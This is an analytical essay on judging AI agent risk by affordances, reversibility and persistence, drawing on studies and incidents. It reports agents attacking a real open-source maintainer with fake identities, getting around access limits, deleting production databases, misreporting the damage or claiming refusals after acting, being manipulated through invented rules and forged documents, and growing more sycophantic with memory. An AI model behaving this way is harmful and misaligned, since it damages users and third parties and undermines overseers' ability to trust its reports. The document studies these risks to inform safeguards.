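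The vocabulary is not settled. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses "affordances" for an agentic system's components and design, and "capabilities" for actions like executing code or altering permissions. It advises organizations to judge risk by these actions rather than by particular tools, since one connection to the code-hosting site GitHub can both read proposed changes and commit new code. This is good advice whatever the actions are called. Sharkey and colleagues also count the number of people a system interacts with among its affordances. Treating that number separately, as scale of deployment, is more useful because it calls for a different remedy.

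### Which tools agents have

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 tools that developers published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside software. Stein used a language model to sort the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the system. The model also separated narrow tools, which work in a constrained environment such as a single service, from general tools, which give access to an unconstrained environment such as the web.

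| Kind of tool | Narrow example | General example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Search for event tickets | Search the internet | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Reason through biomedical questions | Audit any website for accessibility | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Send cryptocurrency | Operate a computer by mouse clicks | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% in 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. The share of general-purpose tools grew more slowly, from 41% to 50%, but 94% of general-purpose server downloads were for servers that could act. Perception tools were almost all narrow. So the agents with the most power to change things seem to work in the least controlled environments.

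Most action tools supported work with medium stakes, such as administering computer systems. Even in high-stakes occupations, they usually handled the less consequential tasks. Medical tools could process images, for example, but not authorize prescriptions. Finance was the exception, with the number of servers that had tools for making payments growing from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

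The download figures are a rough proxy for use. They cover only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and they record installations, not whether an agent called a tool. Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a server with a dozen action tools adds a dozen uses even if the agent needs only one. The figures also omit private tools and many ready-made connections in consumer chatbots, and Stein warns that they may mostly show what developers are trying out. The evidence is stronger for the rise in action tools than for the rise in general ones, because human checkers agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time on what a tool does and 72% on how general it is.

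Stein notes that an agent's autonomy depends on how operators configure it, not on its tools, so the study doesn't show that agents have become more autonomous. In a survey Stein cites, 68% of practitioners typically let an agent take no more than ten steps before a person intervened. The study also doesn't measure harm. Stein argues that an agent's tendency to misbehave comes from the underlying model, and that if an agent has this tendency, its tools determine whether it can take harmful actions.

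### A security test with open internet access

An incident at AISI in July 2026 lets us look at access and tendency separately. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge in simulated networks. It gave them internet access to download the software they needed and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

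None of this could have happened without internet access. The agents didn't need to escape from their test environment, because AISI had connected them to the internet for an ordinary purpose. The rest was possible because the project was open to proposals from strangers. AISI says it did not anticipate that agents would use the connection to target people. It had considered the intended use of the connection, but the affordance included every use the connection allowed.

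The model's tendencies also seem to have mattered. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 combined. If access alone had been responsible, we would expect the rates to be more similar. These are small numbers, though, and the runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a prompt error also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. AISI had not told the agents to avoid outsiders, because it had previously been unclear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

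In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled follow-up test at AISI. They resumed the task in a simulation from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, and edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

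Seven models were compared in the same situation, with the same apparent access. Six of them, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. Every run began with an attack already prepared, so the results show how readily a model abandons a harmful plan, not how often it would form one.

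The results suggest that asking a model about its intentions is a poor way to decide whether to trust it with access. AISI took the incident as a reason to work on access and alignment together. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and it presented the alignment failures as a further cause to investigate.

Evaluators may also be wrong about what access they have given. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts AISI's test with three other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In those incidents, a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment connected the models to the internet, which nobody had intended. A list of the permissions that evaluators meant to grant would therefore not have included internet access.

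### Unintended actions on real websites

Claude also took milder unintended actions during evaluations and internal work, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In other cases it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind an access token or a fee, or got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

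Anyone with a working browser could have submitted the form, so that action was among Claude's contextual capabilities from the start. The other actions involved getting past a restriction, which makes them closer to what Sharkey and colleagues call reachable capabilities. For these, the model's behavior helped determine its affordances. A model that looks for a way around an obstacle may have much more access than its operator intended, so the operator's list of permissions is a minimum estimate of what the system can do.

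Cutting off web access works immediately, whatever the reason for the behavior. But it doesn't change the model's tendencies, so the same model might do similar things for a customer who gives it a browser. It can also make evaluations less informative. AISI had allowed internet access so that its tests would reflect what a capable human attacker could do, and it is now building finer network controls that should preserve some of that realism.

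### When one tool reaches almost everything

Affordances are a less useful way to rank systems if most agents have a browser or a command line. A person with a browser can shop, move money, publish accusations and apply for a license, so knowing that two agents both have browsers doesn't show which is more dangerous. Stein sees a related problem for regulators. The risks of a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency are clear, but a browser can download a necessary file or malware, and reviewing each use takes a lot of work.

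Operators can partly solve this problem by considering what a tool connects to as well as the tool itself. A browser with no saved passwords, on a network that permits three websites, gives an agent few options, while the same browser logged in to a company's bank account gives it many more. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats permissions as a separate control because operators can still narrow what a system may do with an affordance that its task requires.

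This helps less with a consumer agent whose users want it to go anywhere. Stein suggests requiring human authentication for consequential actions such as large transfers and legal registrations. That would leave the agent's general access unchanged but reduce its autonomy where a mistake would be serious. For agents like these, we need to know both which actions are possible and which of them a person must approve.

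### Access that nothing uses

Another objection is that access does no harm until a system misuses it. In the formula, a huge S contributes nothing if p, the chance of a harmful action, is zero. In AISI's test, investigators could identify no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs, so a prediction based on internet access alone would have produced mostly false alarms.

The chance of a mistake is rarely zero, and limits on access can matter more than large differences in error rates. Suppose an agent pays a wrong invoice in one task out of 100, and its account has a limit of $50 per payment. Its average loss is at most 50 cents per task. Another agent makes the same mistake only once in 1,000 tasks but has a limit of $50,000, so its average loss could be as high as $50 per task, 100 times the first agent's maximum.

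Affordances are also easier to assess in advance than tendencies. An operator can read a spending limit before the agent runs. Sharkey and colleagues point out that evaluators must observe a system in a representative sample of settings to establish a tendency, and the range of possible settings is enormous. The experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that a model's answers about an action may not predict whether it will take that action. Even an honest model's access can be dangerous if an attacker redirects the model through a prompt injection.

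A model's tendencies still matter. If a company had to give one of two models the same broad access, it should choose the one less inclined to misuse it. If the company can withhold that access, it doesn't need to know as precisely how inclined each model is to misuse it.

### Autonomy scores that already count impact

Some measures of autonomy include affordances. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Cihon and colleagues, proposes scoring an agent by inspecting its orchestration code, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools. The paper assesses two attributes, impact and oversight, and demonstrates the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. Inspecting the code avoids some of the cost and risk of running the agent to test it.

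On a score like this, an agent that gained permission to delete records could be rated more "autonomous" even if people supervised it as closely as before. If such scores predicted harm, it would be hard to tell whether the lack of oversight or the power to delete things caused it. Mitchell and colleagues' five-level scale has the same problem. Reporting impact and oversight separately would keep the practical advantages of code inspection and show an operator whether to remove a tool or add a reviewer.

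Code inspection is also likely to miss some affordances. The code may show that an agent has a browser, but not which accounts the user has logged in to or whether an outside project accepts contributions from anyone. Those facts depend on the deployment and can change after the inspection.

### Acting through people

A chat-only system has no tools, but it can affect the world if someone acts on its answers. Sharkey and colleagues therefore count a monitor and the person looking at it as one of the interfaces through which a system's output has effects. They imagine a dangerous system connected to the outside only by a terminal that researchers use to talk to it. If it were capable enough, it might persuade the researchers to give it internet access. Such a system would have small contextual capabilities but very large reachable capabilities. *The Loss of Control Playbook* likewise recommends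 allowing for the possibility that advanced future systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances.

In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 could propose code to the project but needed a maintainer to accept it, so it tried, unsuccessfully, to influence the maintainer. It had internet access and could create accounts, which gave it ways to apply pressure that a chatbot doesn't have. A chatbot can only use its conversation with the user, although that user may already trust it.

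The effects a chat-only system can have therefore depend on who reads its answers. A hospital pharmacist who follows its advice can change a patient's medication, while a student asking the same question for an essay cannot. Because the system has no tools to remove, an operator can only restrict who uses it, change what it will tell them, or help them check its answers before they act.

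## Reversibility: what can be undone

The damage that a system's access makes possible may not last if someone can undo it. Reversibility depends on whether anyone can restore the earlier state, who can do it, what it will cost, and whether they can do it before the harm spreads. If an agent moves a meeting to the wrong day, anyone with access to the calendar can move it back for free, but that no longer helps much once a client has flown in for the wrong date.

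*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent responsible must already have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Restoring a private file from a backup can meet all three, but restoring a leaked file cannot meet the last, because its readers will still know what was in it.

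Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is compensable if people can make up for it at a known and limited cost without restoring everything exactly, as some refunds do.

### Reversibility and severity

Whether an action can be undone does not determine how serious it is. Permanently deleting a program's temporary files may harm nobody, while an hour-long outage of an airline's booking system can strand thousands of people even though engineers can restart it.

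*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) varies the intensity of a harm and its reversibility separately. The researchers took 157 records of agents running into risks during ordinary tasks, cut each record off at a decision point, and asked 20 models to choose the next action. They then edited the scenarios. An edit might raise the intensity by replacing a scheduling error in a message with leaked passwords, or lower the reversibility by replacing a soft delete, which keeps a recoverable copy for a while, with a permanent one. Three language models judged whether each chosen action was safe.

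In scenarios where no action could safely fulfill the request, edits to oversight and scale produced the highest average rates of unsafe action, at 60% and 57%. Edits to reversibility produced a lower rate, and edits to harm intensity produced 38%. These averages come from different sets of scenarios, so they don't isolate the effect of each property. In a more informative paired comparison, 45 of the 86 cases in which a model had acted safely in the original scenario became unsafe when an edit removed oversight.

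In one scenario, most of the models shown did not send customers' personal data to a marketing agency. They all sent it when the scenario was edited so that the user had authorized the sharing in advance and was now unavailable. The edit also described the data as standard marketing information, which may explain part of the change. The results still suggest that autonomy may make harmful actions more likely as well as harder to catch.

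### Counting the options an action destroys

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) treat reversibility formally in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They wanted reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, to avoid needless damage while doing a task. The simplest approach is to penalize an agent if it can no longer return to a chosen baseline state, but this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Once an agent has broken one, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

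Relative reachability measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

**d(s; s′) = the average, over all states x, of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)**

Here, s is the current state and s′ is the baseline. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach state x from s. In the simplest case, R is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it cannot.

Suppose a room has three vases, each intact or broken, and nobody can repair them. There are eight possible states. While all three vases are intact, the agent can reach all eight. If it breaks one, it loses access to the four states in which that vase is intact, so d = 4/8 = 0.5. If it breaks all three, it can reach only one state, so d = 7/8 = 0.875. The simpler measure would be 1 in both cases.

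The agent's reward is its task reward minus d times a chosen weight. The agent would still break eggs to make an omelette if the task reward was large enough, but it would walk around a vase when crossing a room. The formula can also account for slow repairs by counting a state N steps away as γ<sup>N</sup>, where γ is less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a state ten steps away counts as 0.35.

If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people want. In one simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, such an agent takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it. They avoid this by comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

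Ordinary backups have a similar problem. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, then someone else changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved that work, but required a person's help when both edits were on the same line. A good repair therefore removes the effects of the mistake, which may not mean restoring the earlier state.

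Relative reachability is hard to apply outside small simulations, because nobody can list every state of a company's computer systems. It also gives all states equal weight, so breaking a vase could count as much as deleting a customer database. And it measures only what the agent itself can restore, while in practice the person who can undo the damage may work for another company.

### Two agents delete the wrong files

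Suppose two coding agents work unattended for an hour and each deletes the wrong files. They have the same autonomy and make the same kind of mistake.

| Question | Version-controlled folder | Production database, with backups the agent can delete |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone restore the files? | Yes, if the history includes them | Only if another copy exists out of the agent's reach |
| Who can do it? | The developer | Perhaps only the hosting company |
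| What does it cost? | A command and a few minutes | Perhaps days of lost business and manual work |
| Can they do it before the harm spreads? | Usually, because customers don't use the folder | Probably not, because customers rely on the data immediately |

Suppose each deletion would cause $10,000 of damage if nobody repaired it. If people can repair 99% of the damage in the folder and 5% in the database, the remaining losses are $100 and $9,500. The company could remove much of this difference by backing up the database to an account the agent can't access, without making the agent any less autonomous.

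### Replit, PocketOS and a gym waitlist

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted company founder Jason Lemkin's production database during a freeze on changes. In posts that LatestLY quotes, Lemkin wrote that Replit had told him a rollback was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described its rollback feature as covering database changes.

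Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's response included separating development databases from production ones, improving rollback and working on a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes how to restore a production database to an earlier point in time, with seven days of history on one of its plans.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database on April 24, 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The hosting company, Railway, says in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it control of the whole account, and used it to delete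 the storage volume that held the production data. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, says the deletion included the backups in the volume and took nine seconds.

Railway, which keeps separate disaster backups off site, later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. But recovery could not undo the disruption. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* describes a 30-hour crisis at PocketOS, whose customers had to reconstruct months of bookings by hand.

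A person had made much the same mistake eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked Railway for help after deleting the wrong volume with the same command. An employee replied that deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, were immediate and permanent. Deletions through the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. The harm came from a dangerous command that both people and agents could use, although an agent may use such commands more often and with less thought. After the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour recovery period for API deletions.

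The third case involved much less damage. A man in Australia was using an agent to book gym classes, and asked whether it could move him to the top of a waitlist. Schneier recounts in *AI Genie in the Wild* that the agent tested this by removing the person in first place. When the user asked it to undo the removal, the agent reported that it could not, according to the AI Incident Database. The agent's permissions let it cancel the person's place but not restore it, though gym staff might have been able to.

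### Approval before irreversible actions

A common remedy is to require human approval before an agent does anything irreversible. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's data appeared irreversible, so users would have few requests to review if software could identify those calls accurately. But suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, eight of which are irreversible, and a filter flags all eight but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. The user would receive about 107 requests for approval, of which 99 are false alarms, and may well stop reading them.

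Waghmare and Sufi estimated this burden by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs. Their gate requires approval unless an action has no effect or someone can restore the earlier state exactly. It would have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have required it 1,895 times, so their more detailed classification didn't reduce interruptions.

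It flagged all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could attribute to successful attacks, while the simpler rule flagged 18. It caught the extra cases only because it treated web access as a way for data to leak out. The replay doesn't show how often users would have refused the harmful requests.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, describes several other ways approval gates can fail. An agent may skip the gate, the gate may not cover the operation that matters, or the agent may inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to approve. The PocketOS deletion is an example of missing coverage, because the protections in Railway's dashboard didn't apply to its API. Lemkin's freeze on changes failed because it was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the software enforced it.

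A delay before permanent deletion can help even if nobody recognized the danger beforehand, but someone still has to notice in time. If an agent deletes a database on Friday at 5 p.m. and nobody checks until Monday morning, a 48-hour recovery period will have ended. A delay is also less practical when an action has to take effect immediately, and it can't undo a leak of confidential information once someone has read it. It makes sense to save approvals for actions like these and make the rest easier to undo.

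The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and other organizations, considers stakes as well as reversibility. According to Wang and colleagues, its approach adjusts real-time failure detection to both to determine when a system should halt. This seems better than deciding by reversibility alone, because it could let a system permanently delete temporary files but stop it from taking a hospital's records offline for an hour.

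### Recognizing irreversible actions in advance

Agents don't reliably know when not to act. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests this ability, found that some agents took irreversible actions and then claimed to have refused. Replit's agent instead overstated the damage it had done, describing a recoverable loss as permanent. Abdelwahab argues that agents often don't understand the difference between production and staging, so they may delete something without realizing that a business depends on it.

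People also find these judgments difficult. Sufi reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, and settled on ratings for 148. Only 75 of these matched the draft labels in the project's own registry. For another 67, Sufi rated the action as harder to undo than the draft label indicated. This isn't an error rate, because neither set of labels is known to be correct, but it suggests that experts could disagree about many common tools.

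Whether an action can be undone can depend on the setting. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a simple box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. Any single label for "close tab", whether reversible or irreversible, would therefore be wrong in some cases.

Documentation would have helped in both database incidents. Replit's documentation described the rollback that its agent said was impossible, and Railway's warned that the API command would permanently delete the volume. But written instructions can be incomplete. In one test, a documented method of undoing a change in Git, a version control system, restored the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge. Practicing restoring the data before giving an agent access is safer, and would also show who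 has the authority to do it and how long it takes.

### Are words reversible?

Wang and colleagues argue that harm is harder to undo when systems act, because people can correct or retract an output, whereas an action may destroy what they need to reverse it. This is reasonable for the output itself, but the harm from an output usually comes from what people do after reading it.

Suppose a chatbot tells someone she has 28 days to appeal a legal decision, when she has 14. If she learns of the mistake on day 10, she can still appeal, but by day 20 a correction may be useless. The chatbot had no tools and took no action, but it contributed to a loss that could be harder to reverse than an agent's deletion of a backed-up file.

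Even the statement may be hard to correct. Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft Copilot produced false claims that a German journalist had committed crimes he had reported on. The company removed the result, but it reappeared after three days. A correction may also fail to reach everyone who saw the original claim, and some of them may already have turned the person down for a job. No correction can help someone who has died after relying on a chatbot's answers.

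Wang and colleagues identified 42 incidents in which the affected people had no effective way to repair the harm. The system had low autonomy in 22 of those incidents, so keeping a person involved at each step doesn't guarantee that anyone can undo the result. These counts don't show that systems with low and high autonomy are equally likely to cause irreparable harm, because nobody knows how often each kind was used.

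Chat-only systems have the advantage of giving people time to check an answer before they act on it. The woman with the legal deadline could check the date on the court's website before relying on the chatbot's answer. In the formula for expected harm, a chatbot may have a high c, the share of mistakes that people catch in time, but a low r, the share of the resulting damage that they can repair. If she trusts the answer and doesn't check it, the extra time doesn't protect her, and a missed deadline can't be restored from a backup.

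## Persistence: memory, standing permissions and continuous operation

Some harms develop over weeks or months because an AI system retains memory, keeps standing permissions after the task they were granted for ends, or continues running without a new prompt.

Memory, standing permissions and continuous operation often occur separately. A chatbot that remembers its user's job may be unable to do anything between conversations. A coding agent may start each task with no memory but find a password that someone left on the computer last month. A program that checks a server every minute can run for years without remembering the previous check.

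Memory is now common in products that only answer when someone asks. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen et al., 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have it. These products usually save short statements, such as "the user is vegetarian", and insert them into the model's instructions at the start of each new conversation. The user still starts every exchange and reads every reply, so memory makes the product more persistent without making it more autonomous.

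Reactive systems can also keep access for too long. Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft Copilot kept returning content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The owners thought they had withdrawn access, but Copilot was still using cached copies.

### Three weeks running a vending machine

In late 2025, a customized Claude agent called Claudius ran a snack business in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. It ordered stock, set prices and answered customers on the chat app Slack, while the reporter Joanna Stern loaded the machine by hand. According to her account, which To Vima carried, Claudius was strict about the rules when only a handful of colleagues could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, until it announced a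 free-for-all. When another cited an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, it cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The business was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

Anthropic and its partner, Andon Labs, suggested that Claudius's context window may have filled up with instructions and conversations, making it easier for Claudius to lose track of its goals. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. If so, persistence helped cause the losses. But an agent with no memory might also have believed the invented rule. After a week, the team installed a newer model and gave Claudius a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its boss. Claudius went back to rejecting price cuts until a journalist produced forged board documents. The two agents then made everything free again.

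Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) presents the newsroom trial as deliberate adversarial testing, and the model had fewer guardrails than the public version of Claude. Claudius also ran shops in Anthropic's own offices, where weeks with losses became rare. Improvements there included a customer database and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. So the agent did better with more persistent records, at least when they were accurate and relevant to its job. Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining problems came from training the model to be helpful, which would affect an agent with or without memory.

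### An engineer's access in an agent's hands

In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Wang and colleagues recount that Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that a 13-hour interruption followed.

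Amazon disputes much of this account. It calls the interruption brief and says it affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It attributes the outage to a misconfigured role and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same thing. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* quotes the company as calling the outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue." Amazon says Kiro asks for authorization by default but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

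Even if Amazon is right, the case shows how an agent can receive permissions that were meant for a person's whole job. Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. An engineer may need broad access for a year of varied work, but an agent fixing one bug probably needs very little of it. A temporary permission covering only that bug would have limited the damage, even with no closer supervision of Kiro. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

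An agent deleted PocketOS's database using another standing permission, a token that someone had issued for managing web domains. The agent did not need any memory of earlier work to use the token.

### Processes that run while nobody is watching

Anthropic's staff sometimes woke up to find that Claudius and Seymour Cash had been messaging each other all night about "eternal transcendence". This seems to have done little harm, and firmer instructions largely stopped it. But a process that runs overnight can repeat a harmful mistake for hours.

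A persistent agent can carry out instructions that nobody remembers giving, or that an attacker has added. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which an attacker reached a trading agent's dashboard and used deceptive prompts to make the agent move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet. The attack would have been harder if a person had needed to start each transfer, though that person might still have approved them.

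Long runs can also reveal unwanted behavior that evaluations miss, as OpenAI found with an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The company paused access, built new tests from the behavior it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. The long runs may have caused the behavior, or simply given staff more chances to see it.

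### Does memory make chatbots more agreeable?

Several experiments have tested whether memory increases sycophancy. In the most realistic, reported in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 US students used a chatbot for two weeks, making an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit, in which the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

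Each model answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile distilled from that history. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
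| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profiles came with instructions to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues think these instructions may have mattered more than the information about the student. Unrelated conversations about facts and writing also raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three of the models. Commercial products may build and use profiles differently, so the table doesn't show how much memory features change those products' answers.

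A larger experiment at Meta found a smaller average effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement from particular fictional users. It counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

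Bhattacharjee and colleagues also placed long conversations before the message. Conversations that revealed a user's personality raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.55 points, even when they came from a different fictional user. A technical conversation of the same length lowered it by 1.45 points. When the technical conversation came between the profile and the message, the combined increase was only 2.42 points. So the kind of information and its position mattered more than the amount of text. Jain and colleagues' result with unrelated conversations conflicts with this, but they used different models, texts and scoring.

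Pulipaka and colleagues report much higher failure rates. Across 18 models, the median rate was 97% on questions where a stored belief could bias the answer and 53% on questions where an irrelevant memory could intrude. However, they used a search procedure to find the combinations of memories and questions most likely to cause these failures. The percentages show that almost every model is vulnerable, but they don't show that ordinary users would see such failures in most conversations.

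### Long conversations and weaker safeguards

A user can also carry information forward by keeping one conversation open for weeks. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

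*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) tested this with real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers replayed short stretches of these conversations to newer models and scored the next reply. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0% of replies failed to discourage self-harm. That share rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages.

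Conversation length still had an effect after Moore and colleagues controlled for how often the same behavior had already appeared, so copying from earlier replies doesn't seem to fully explain the results. Another 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behavior, such as endorsing a user's delusion, by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. They found no distinguishable effect on sycophancy. The models were continuing harmful conversations that other chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had helped create, so the results don't show that the newer models would have reached the same point on their own.

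Longer conversations aren't always harmful. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested three models on factual questions within longer conversations and found that most effects were neutral or beneficial. The most worrying exception was Qwen2.5, which became less accurate and said "I don't know" less often as misleading conversations grew longer. Developers may also be able to strengthen safeguards. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

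### Memory as a safeguard

Suppose someone tells a chatbot on Monday that he wants to die, and on Thursday asks which medicines are dangerous together. A chatbot with memory of Monday's conversation might recognize that he is in danger, while one without it has only Thursday's question, which could have come from a worried parent.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate model that writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs. The company keeps these summaries for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests that spread the warning signs across several conversations, OpenAI's updates improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The company does not give the starting rates, so it is hard to know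 how many failures remain. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained mistakes.

A general profile stored in memory made models more likely to agree with users, while a stored safety summary made a model more cautious. Developers may not have to choose between avoiding harmful uses of memory and keeping the useful ones, because Pulipaka and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how well models did at each. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the harmful cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using relevant memories.

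### Does persistence improve the prediction?

A complete list of affordances would already contain most of the information about standing permissions. If the list for Kiro's task had included everything the engineer's access allowed, it would have shown the danger without a separate score for persistence. The separate score is useful mainly for identifying a remedy, which is to make permissions expire. Continuous operation overlaps with autonomy, since a process that runs all night usually does a lot between human check-ins. But a scheduled process that needs approval for every action runs continuously with little autonomy.

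Memory can affect risk independently of autonomy and affordances. In the experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed inappropriately more often with a profile than without one, although their autonomy and tools were the same. Memory can therefore raise p, the chance that an output is harmful, in the formula for expected harm. But without a profile, the 14 models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so for most users the choice of model probably matters more than whether it has a memory.

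A system can also be very dangerous without much persistence. Wang and colleagues describe how Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's cache, ran a command that deleted the user's entire drive partition. Attempts to recover the data largely failed. Limiting the command to one folder would have prevented this, but giving the agent no memory and a permission that expired after an hour would not have.

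By contrast, a chatbot can do damage slowly, over months. Suppose a woman consults one 100 times about her small business, and in each session there is a 1% chance that it makes a serious mistake about her finances. Without memory, we would expect about one session to contain a mistake. If the chatbot saves each mistake and relies on it from then on, we would expect about 37 sessions to be affected. If saved facts expire after ten sessions, the number falls to about nine. She could reduce it further by correcting the saved facts, but only if the product lets her see them and she recognizes the error.

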